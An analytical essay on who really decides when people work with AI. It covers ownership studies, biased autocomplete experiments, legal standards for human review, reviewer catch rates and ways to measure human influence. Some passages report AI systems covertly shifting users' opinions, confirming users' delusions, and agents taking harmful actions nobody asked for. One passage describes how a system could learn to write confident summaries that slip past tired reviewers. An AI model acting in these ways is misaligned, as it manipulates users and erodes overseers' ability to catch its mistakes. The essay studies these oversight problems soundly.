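In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Sixty-four people described at least one. They tended to feel ownership when they had led the process, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten its output, but not when they had only approved suggestions. One respondent said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." In the flight simulator, too, people felt less responsible for a manoeuvre when they only approved the system's heading. In cases like these, the feeling is probably a fair guide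 to who made the decision, since someone who leads has more chances to change the result.

People could feel that work was theirs without having the skill to do it themselves. 42% said they could definitely have done the task they felt was theirs without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't draw, and felt that they had realised their vision through the AI's pictures. The disowned tasks were more often routine emails and formatting.

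How much credit people claim also depends on which part of the work they care about. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* separates ownership of the style, the ideas and the effort, and cites research in which academic writers cared most about their ideas and creative writers about their language. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents complained that an AI-written text "sounded nothing like me". Someone who feels this way about an AI-written email turning down a job may give herself too little credit, because she made the decision to turn it down.

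Respondents also disowned work they didn't understand. One who had used AI to write software understood little of the code and didn't "even feel responsible for it", though they expected that they might have to repair it later. A programmer who delivers code without reading it is as responsible for it as the official is for a plan she signs unread, even if it's natural not to feel that way.

Bad suggestions sometimes increased people's sense of ownership. One respondent felt more ownership "because AI failed so horribly", and others worked out what they wanted by seeing suggestions they disliked. Working that out is a real contribution, but it could also mislead people. Someone who rejects two poor plans and accepts the third may feel more in charge than someone who accepts the first, even if the system favoured the same plan in both cases.

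Wei and colleagues recruited people through their own networks, social media and university mailing lists, and most respondents were highly educated, heavy users of AI. The respondents also chose their own examples. One contrasted "a task that I wanted to have ownership of" with one they would rather not have had to do at all. So leading the work may make people feel it is theirs, or people may take the lead in work they already care about.

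One experiment gives a better idea of whether people who feel in control use that control. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. The researchers planted spelling or grammatical errors in some of its suggestions. Half the participants watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked.

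People who saw the fuller explanation found the assistant easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the faulty suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much. But a pilot with eight people had indicated the opposite, so the result needs repeating.

People's sense of control seemed to depend less on what they knew about the assistant than on what it let them do, such as request, accept, reject and edit suggestions. Rismani and colleagues base this on qualitative observations, not a comparison of interfaces. The finding fits what Draxler and colleagues found about editing. But the errors left in the letters show that people often didn't reject bad suggestions, even though they could.

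### Opinions that arrive with the wording

An assistant that completes people's sentences can change their opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The others saw text suggested by GPT-3 whenever they paused, and hidden instructions slanted the suggestions toward the view either that social media is good or that it is bad.

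People whose assistant praised social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and people with a critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains only part of this, because even people who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

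In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The shifts in opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked people about the assistant.

| What people said about the assistant | When it shared their view | When it opposed their view |
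|---|---|---|
| Its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| It inspired or changed their argument | 34% | About 20% |

These figures come with a complication. People reported their original view only at the end, and the assistant had slightly affected that answer too.

Most people were wrong about the assistant, since 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the side it had been set to favour. It is harder to tell how many were wrong about whether it had influenced their opinion. The assistant set to favour social media raised the share of people who called social media good by ten percentage points, so many who denied being influenced may have been right. As with the stockings, comparing groups can't show which people were affected.

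Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in the biased-autocomplete experiments that Requarth describes, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. More than 2,500 people took part in two studies, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Besides the death penalty, the topics included standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary of other coverage, reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

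Scientific American reports that opinions moved towards the AI's position even among people who used none of its text. Someone in this group could truthfully say that she wrote every word, and software comparing her essay with the AI's suggestions would find no copied text, yet the AI may have influenced the opinion she expressed. A newspaper column can also change people's minds, and nobody would call the columnist a co-author of what a reader writes next, but readers of a column usually know that someone is trying to persuade them.

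Neither warning people beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards helped, according to Neuroscience News. This surprised the researchers because such explanations can protect people against misinformation. Perhaps a general warning helps little when each particular suggestion then seems reasonable.

### Handing over personal decisions

Most people in these experiments had little at stake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

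Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential" because one can seldom tell from a conversation what someone truly values or what they did next. They also counted conversations with signs that the harm had occurred, such as the user expressing regret. Language models rated the conversations, which protected users' privacy. The table uses the rounded rates for severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the research.

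| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only the AI on moral questions | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

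The last column includes both moderate and severe cases, and it probably misses many people who never returned to tell Claude what happened. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. These rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so this test doesn't separate "moderate" from "severe" very well.

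Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgements or actions. The share was below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but above average where there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs.

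People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the pattern is a reason for companies not to treat approval as evidence that users are in control. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score responses during training. On 360 invented prompts, the model neither strongly favoured disempowering replies nor reliably discouraged them.

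Some users asked Claude what to send to a partner or relative, sent what it suggested, and regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". "It wasn't me" may be fair if it refers to the wording. If they meant that the decision wasn't theirs, they were underclaiming, because they had asked for the message and chosen to send it. Anthropic stresses that users mostly gave up their judgement voluntarily. In the experiment with coloured balls, people felt more control when they won, so some of these users might have claimed the message as their own if it had worked.

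By contrast, some of the users who adopted false beliefs knew that Claude had influenced them and were grateful, telling it "you've opened my eyes". Knowing that they have been influenced doesn't protect people who believe the influence was an improvement.

### When people claim too much or too little

Inflated authorship occurs in some situations but not others. None of these studies measured felt ownership, public credit, awareness and effective control together, so explaining when it occurs requires combining their results. People seem to judge ownership largely by what they can see themselves doing and by whether the result resembles them, but neither reliably shows how much effective control they had.

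People are therefore most likely to overclaim when they do a lot of visible work but the AI decides something less visible, such as which criterion to use or which side of an argument to consider. The Greenfields analysts spent about an hour directing the agent and checking its output, the kind of activity that made Wei and colleagues' respondents feel ownership. People are also more likely to overclaim when a suggestion matches what they already think, because they are then less likely to notice a bias.

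People probably claim too little credit when the AI's contribution is easy to see and their own is not. This happens when the wording sounds unlike them, when the task is a chore they were glad to delegate, or when their main contribution came long before the result. A bad outcome may have the same effect.

Public credit also depends on the form, as the postcards suggest, and on the audience. Some of Wei and colleagues' respondents would hide their use of AI even in work they were proud of, because they feared others would assume they had done nothing. One worked for a company that encouraged the use of AI, where people have less reason to hide it. What people say about who did the work may therefore reflect their workplace more than their actual contribution.

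The transport official could make both mistakes about the same bus plan. She might take too much credit for choosing the shuttles because she spent an afternoon rewriting plan B in her own style. She might also take too little credit for the criteria she wrote a month earlier.

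## What human review of AI proposals must do, and what it does

Lawmakers have to define what a person must do before a decision counts as human. They can't find out who made a decision by asking the person who signed it, since people claim too much credit in some situations and too little in others. Some rules require only that a person take part, while others also require that the person know enough to judge the AI's proposal, have the power to reject it, or form a view independently of it.

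These rules mostly protect individuals, so they probably wouldn't cover the bus plan. But suppose the transport official also decides which disabled residents get free travel passes. An AI system reads each application, scores how likely the person is to qualify, and drafts a letter, which she approves before it goes out.

### What counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

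Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An official who approves 300 letters an hour without reading them has taken part in each decision, so on a literal reading the article doesn't apply. The EU's data protection authorities reject that reading. Under their guidance, human review counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

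The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the credit score. SCHUFA explained only its general method and argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender formally made the decision but only the agency, which denied deciding anything, could explain the score.

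This ruling comes close to the view that whoever makes the options decides. If the official's approvals nearly always follow the score on the travel pass applications, Article 22 may treat the score as the decision, even though she signed every letter. But the Court didn't define how heavily an official must rely on the score for this to apply. Also, an official who read every file and agreed with a good system would leave much the same record as one who read nothing.

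Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These include systems that authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the Act requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

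An amendment has postponed these duties. They will apply to uses such as benefits and hiring from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained how to comply with the requirement or who exactly the human should be.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated assessment of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement are meaningful. The Act also permits more automation. Organisations may make solely automated decisions if the people affected can make representations,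 ask for human intervention and challenge the result, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written while Parliament was considering the law. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, which the travel pass applications would contain.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a more demanding standard. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its September 2026 report as finding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view. The committee can only make recommendations, and the government made no commitments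 by its deadline for responding, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

| Source of the standard | Presence | Competence | Power to override | Independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | In guidance only | In guidance only | No |
| SCHUFA ruling | Not enough if the person relies strongly on a score | No | No | Indirectly, through how strongly the person relies on the score |
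| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, through awareness of automation bias |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, and it must be "meaningful" | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Not spelled out, though profiling counts |
| Joint Committee (recommendation) | Not enough | Yes | Added by Crick | Yes |

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to secure. The official may be well trained and free to overrule the system, but if she sees a score of 20% before she opens an application, she will read the application with that score in mind. None of the rules sets a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could meet the conditions for good review without knowing how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

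### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Scholars doubted human review well before AI agents were common. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. As Crick recounts, Green argued that the policies often gave people tasks that the evidence suggested they could not do reliably, and could give false reassurance about flawed systems.

Later experiments show more specifically when review fails. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of the five answers correct, which deserved 8, while others saw work with only one correct, which deserved 2. All of them had a list showing which answers were right. Half were told that a colleague had given the mark, and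 half that an AI system had.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks averaged 1.4 points away from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 if they thought AI had. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the gap by 22% after adjusting for differences such as teachers' subjects and counties. The unadjusted increase is about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

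Perhaps more surprisingly, the teachers left much of the error in place whatever the label. They had a list that practically gave them the answer, yet they removed only about half of a three-point error when the mark was too harsh, and less when it was too generous. Some may have thought a mark should reflect more than the number of correct answers, but many were probably drawn towards the 5.

It's less clear why teachers were more willing to leave a harsh AI mark alone. Goulas and colleagues think teachers saw the strict AI as competent, and in their statistical analysis this perception accounts for much of the effect. But they also report that teachers on average rated the human grader as more able, even when the mark was harsh. Teachers gave these ratings only after they had graded the work, so the ratings could partly be justifications for what they had already done.

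Checking is much harder when the reviewer doesn't know the subject. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

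After this research, people were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less then. Their final answers were correct 73–74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer unread would have done slightly better. GPT-4 also gave half the participants questions meant to help them check its work, but these did not improve their accuracy. Subject experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions about wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert to the truth.

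Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding nothing can justify more confidence, but how much more depends on how good the search was. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a weak search exposes one in five of its wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Finding no problem should then raise someone's confidence only to 79%. If the search exposed four in five wrong answers, finding no problem would justify 94% confidence. People researching surgery for the first time can hardly know which kind of search they have done.

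Models newer than GPT-4 make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder for a non-expert to find. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study in which people working with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On its factual questions, people who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who got it wrong. This is consistent with a simple strategy in which people answer when they know and otherwise accept what the model says. That strategy improves accuracy, but it provides no check on the model when people don't know the answer, which is when they most need one.

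### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Someone using a programming agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions in a day. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

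Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. In each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

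Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify letting that automated check approve actions. It made this "auto mode" the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The testers also had little reason to worry about damage, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. An engineer whose company could lose its database would probably be more careful. But even if people caught dangerous commands at three times the 13.6% rate in real work, they would still miss most of them.

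Data from real use provide some support for this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to these modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had created rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. In each case, the user had made one decision instead of hundreds, like the official who adopts a rule of accepting the system's recommendation.

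People are much more selective about plans than about commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections may only be requests for small changes, but they suggest that people exercise more judgement when a proposal concerns their goals. They know those goals better than the agent does, and they see far fewer plans than commands. Counting every click equally would therefore hide how often users reject plans and make it look as if they approve almost everything.

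### Whether oversight makes people worse at it

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that reviewing many harmless requests makes people worse at spotting a harmful one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the damage outlasts a tiring session and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when the machine fails.

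Someone using an AI agent has to do their own work while checking whether each action is safe, remembering the overall plan and following a lot of fast-moving text. Mitchell and colleagues think designers have mostly left users to manage this alone. They cite research in which experienced programmers saved effort by trusting that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts are sensible, but they fail if the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the problem.

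Human review could create a worrying feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a proposal because its summary is fluent. The developer records the approval as a success and trains the system to produce similar proposals. The system becomes better at writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, and reviewers then look even less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval rather than carefully checked work.

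Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and they call the loop only a potential one. Some of their evidence for declining skills is self-reported, and Anthropic's result shows a decline within a session, not a lasting loss of ability. People might also adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns information for people to assess, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it carries out a long plan. They accept that better explanations would help, but not that they would solve the problem, because a tired reviewer may not read an explanation carefully and a wrong one can mislead.

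Automated checks deal with fatigue but not with the irony of automation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business depends on. Someone who lets auto mode handle everything else will come to those reviews with less practice than someone who has been checking commands. That practice may not have been worth much, though, given how few dangerous commands the testers caught.

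Reviewers can also delegate the review to AI. McClune describes a report that several contractors who grade AI answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A company that required a human grade for each answer would have had a person in the loop but not that person's judgement.

### Courses of action in ten seconds

Military planners call a possible plan for achieving an objective a course of action. Traditionally, staff officers draft several and the commander selects one. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software drafted the courses of action and people assessed and selected from them.

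The Air Force reported that in its second experiment, the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it. A Space Force general involved in the programme cautioned that not all of the options were viable. Someone therefore had to recognise the bad ones under time pressure, without having worked through the problem.

Reviewing every AI-generated option could be hard. If a staff would have drafted three courses of action and the software generates 30 times as many, there are 90 to read. At two minutes each, reading them would take three hours, which would use up the time the software saved. In practice, either people skim or the software also filters and ranks the options. If it presents its best three, the operator has as many options as before, but nobody on the staff has seen the other 87.

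Staff who stop drafting plans also lose what they would have learned by drafting them. Officers who try to write a plan discover that a road is too narrow or that two units need the same fuel, and they can warn the commander. Officers who only select a plan rely on what the software has written about those problems. That knowledge may be worth losing if the software's plans are better than theirs, as they may often be. But then the main human influence on the outcome comes from whoever set the software's objectives and limits, even though the person who selects the plan still formally makes the decision.

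The EU's AI Act would provide no protection here, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### The person who takes the blame

If a plan fails, investigators will look first for the person who approved it. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to a complex automated system, such as this approver, can take the blame for its failures even with little control over what it did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation behind it.

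One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators thought it was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close. They made a serious error, partly because of what the designers had chosen to show them.

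In a more recent case, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also blamed Uber for failing to assess the risks properly, supervise its drivers and guard against the complacency that automation causes. The driver was partly to blame, but had sole responsibility for watching a system that needed attention only occasionally, a job people are known to do badly.

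Elish's cases suggest that the official's employer might blame her if someone is hurt because the system wrongly reported that the footbridge could carry the crowds. Her name is on the plan, and the file may show that she could have asked an engineer. The system's developer could point out that it had advised users to check its output.

Organisations can also pass blame to one another. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. It wants responsibility for preventing harm to rest with those best able to prevent it. If the law followed that principle, a requirement for human approval would not by itself release the developer or the employer from that responsibility.

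### What an imperfect check is worth

A reviewer who misses most mistakes can still do some good. Suppose the travel pass system wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 applicants, and the official catches only 14% of these mistakes, about the same share as Anthropic's testers. Her checks still get 28 people a pass they are entitled to. As long as she doesn't wrongly overturn as many good decisions, and the checks don't take up time that would do more good elsewhere, they are worth continuing even though she misses the other 172 mistakes.

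But review can backfire if it makes everyone else less careful. If the city relaxes its testing because an official will see every letter, wrongful refusals might rise from 200 to 240. The official would correct 14% of them, leaving about 206, so applicants as a group would be slightly worse off than without her. This is one way the false reassurance that worried Green could cause harm.

A second check is also less useful if it tends to miss the same mistakes as the first. Anthropic's automated check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and human testers caught only six of those. If the two had missed commands independently, one would expect the testers to catch about 16. Both may have missed some commands because they appeared harmless. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

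Human reviewers add more when they know something the system doesn't. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, but did better than either when the people alone were better than the AI alone. Some of the Greek teachers doubted that an AI could know that a student had been ill, or that a class had missed lessons because its teacher was absent. The transport official might know that a local clinic words its medical letters badly, making eligible patients look ineligible. She could then correct those refusals without reading every application more carefully than the system does.

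Crick describes a 2023 paper in which the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues point out that a person may be in the loop not only to catch errors but also to justify a decision, slow it down or be accountable for it. A reviewer who rarely finds a mistake may still do some of these jobs well. Having a named decider also gives someone a reason to investigate, as the model by Athey and colleagues suggests, and gives the person affected someone to question.

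Elish's argument limits this defence but doesn't defeat it. Blaming the official for a mistake she had no realistic chance of finding won't help her find the next one. It is fairer to hold her answerable for what she could have done, such as reading the file, asking for missing evidence or telling her managers that she had too many cases. Her managers should answer for how many cases they gave her, and the developer for what the system showed her.

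An official's ability to review AI proposals also depends on other people. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight comes from relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. A confident AI assessment may make a professional less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. An official who can phone the developer about an odd score, or hear directly from an applicant, learns things that an approval screen would not show.

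Suppose a resident appeals against the refusal of a travel pass. A named official might be able to listen to him, reread his medical letter and change the decision. If she can only run the application through the same system again, he has someone to complain to, but probably no better chance of getting the pass.

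## Measuring who made a decision

On one view, a person and an AI system can each have a measurable share of the authority over a decision. If a city says that an official decides every application for a travel pass, and a critic says that the scoring system does, they should measure the official's share rather than simply declare an answer. Her share may be small for routine applications and large for unusual ones, and it may shrink as her workload grows.

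*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper about using AI in mathematical research, doubts that such shares are worth calculating. It argues that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless someone specifies what is being measured, since time spent and amount of text would give different answers. Contributions can also depend on each other. A person may restate a problem so that an AI system can prove one step, and that step may make the rest of the person's proof possible. The paper favors having authors describe who did what. This is a good objection to a bare figure such as "70% human", but not to a measure whose quantity is specified.

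### Recording who proposed and who selected

In *Atria Dawn* (2026), a study of people working with AI, humans made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods or parameters, and AI did so in 9.2%. In 55.4% of these decisions, a human selected an option that AI had proposed, so about two-thirds of the options humans selected came from AI. Even among tasks that participants rated infeasible without AI, humans selected the final goal in 144 of 151. The paper concludes that people can rely heavily on AI without leaving final decisions to it.

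Recording separately who proposed an option and who selected it is better than crediting each decision to one party, but it still measures formal authority. The Greenfields analysts also had the final say over every method, even though coin flips had largely determined which methods they chose.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) labels conversations by how much control the human keeps, on a five-step scale from the AI handling the task alone to continuous human involvement. The middle step is an equal partnership in which human and AI together outperform either alone. Anyone who applies this label has to guess whether they did, because a transcript doesn't show how well either would have done alone.

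### Agreement, overrides and the weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the system's recommendation, and the override rate is the share that don't. An office can calculate both from its ordinary records.

Suppose two officials each agree with the travel pass system 95% of the time. One reads every file and would have reached the same decisions without seeing a score. The other approves all but five letters in every 100, which she rejects at random to look diligent. Their agreement rates are identical, even though the system has no influence on the first official's decisions and the second official uses no judgement in making hers.

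The weight of advice deals with this by comparing a person's estimates before and after the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the transport official expects 400 shuttle passengers an hour, the system forecasts 800 and she settles on 500, the weight is 100/400, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The formula fails if the advice equals her first estimate, because it divides by zero. It also needs a first estimate that she formed on her own, which is often missing. In the Greenfields trial, the agent usually gave its view before the analyst had formed one.

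Whether 0.25 is a good weight depends on how large the system's errors are compared with hers, and whether the two are related. If the system's errors are typically half as large as hers and unrelated to them, she would do best with a weight of 0.8. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information when they weren't. On average, the radiologists did no better with the predictions than without them.

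### Changing the advice at random

To calculate a flip rate, researchers have to randomise which option the system favours:

flip rate = P(choose A when the system leans towards A) − P(choose A when it leans towards B)

If people follow a random lean 86% of the time and choose both options equally often overall, the flip rate is 0.86 − 0.14, or 72 percentage points. If we assume that nobody chooses an option merely to defy the system, then 72 people in 100 would choose whichever option it leaned toward, and 28 would choose the same option either way. About half of those 28 get a lean that matches their choice by chance, which raises agreement from 72% to 86%.

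The flip rate can be measured without knowing the right answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that the usual research on overreliance needs a right answer, because it defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice. That definition can't be used when an analyst chooses between two defensible measures of a farm's productivity.

However, a flip rate does not measure the effect of leaving out options, such as the summer closure. It is also an average, so if half of a group always followed the lean and half always defied it, the rate would be zero even though the lean determined every choice.

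### Planting mistakes

When there is a right answer, an organisation can plant mistakes and count how many its reviewers catch. It also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every mistake. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how well people tell two things apart, combines the two rates:

sensitivity (d′) = z(share of mistakes caught) − z(share of correct items rejected)

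Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer who can't tell mistakes from correct items scores 0, and one who catches 87% of mistakes and wrongly rejects 13% of correct items scores about 2.3. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they also rejected 3% of harmless ones, about how often Claude Code's users reject requests in general, they would score about 0.8.

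For numerical judgements, researchers can plant an error and measure how much of it remains after review. When Goulas and colleagues gave Greek teachers a mark that was too harsh, about half of the error remained in the marks they gave. Calculating this figure means assuming that the teachers would have given the fair mark unaided, which may not be true of all of them.

A catch rate applies only to the kind of mistake that someone planted. An official who reliably spots a wrong date of birth may never notice that the system misreads letters from one clinic. Reviewers who know about the test may also look for planted mistakes instead of natural ones.

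### Counting the decision in bits

The system's share of a decision and the person's share can both be measured in bits, the unit of information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 20 equally likely plans takes log₂ 20, or about 4.32, bits.

Suppose the system shows the official three of its 20 plans, and before it does so, each of the 20 is equally likely to be her final choice. Cutting 20 plans to three settles log₂(20/3), or about 2.74 bits. Choosing one of the three settles log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. By this measure, the shortlist accounts for 63% of the decision and her selection for 37%.

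Her share could be much smaller if the system also recommends a plan. If it recommends one of the three at random, and she takes that plan 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, her selection contributes only about 0.57 bits, or 13% of the total.

These figures depend on what counts as a candidate. If the system had drafted 200 plans before showing her the same three, her 1.58 bits would be only 21% of the decision. Bits also don't measure quality, so discarding 17 terrible plans counts for as many bits as discarding 17 excellent ones.

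Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this idea into a general measure of human causal responsibility, by which they mean a person's unique contribution to outcomes:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is everything the automated system contributed. H is Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome, calculated by summing −p × log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. H(Z | Y) is the average number of bits still needed by someone who already knows Y. The human share is 0 if the system's output completely determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of the system.

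The formula gives a surprising result for the example with a 72-point flip rate. Balanced choices between two options carry one bit each. Once we know the lean, 0.58 bits remain:

−0.86 × log₂ 0.86 − 0.14 × log₂ 0.14 ≈ 0.58

So the lean moves choices by 72 points, yet 58% of the information in them remains unexplained.

| How often people follow a random lean | Flip rate | Information the lean leaves unexplained |
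|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 1.00 bit |
| 75% | 50 points | 0.81 bits |
| 86% | 72 points | 0.58 bits |
| 95% | 90 points | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 98 points | 0.08 bits |

The flip rate measures how much more often people choose an option when the system favours it, while entropy measures how much more information we would need to know every choice. Someone who knew all the leans could correctly guess 86 choices in 100, but would not know which 14 were the exceptions. Over a long series, identifying the exceptions would take about 58 yes-or-no answers per 100 choices.

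### Judgement or noise

Some of the remaining 0.58 bits may come from slips, tiredness or whim rather than the person's judgement. Douer and Meyer assume the combined system has no internal noise, so they attribute everything the machine doesn't explain to the human. By this measure, an official who ignored the system and tossed a coin would get a human share of 100%.

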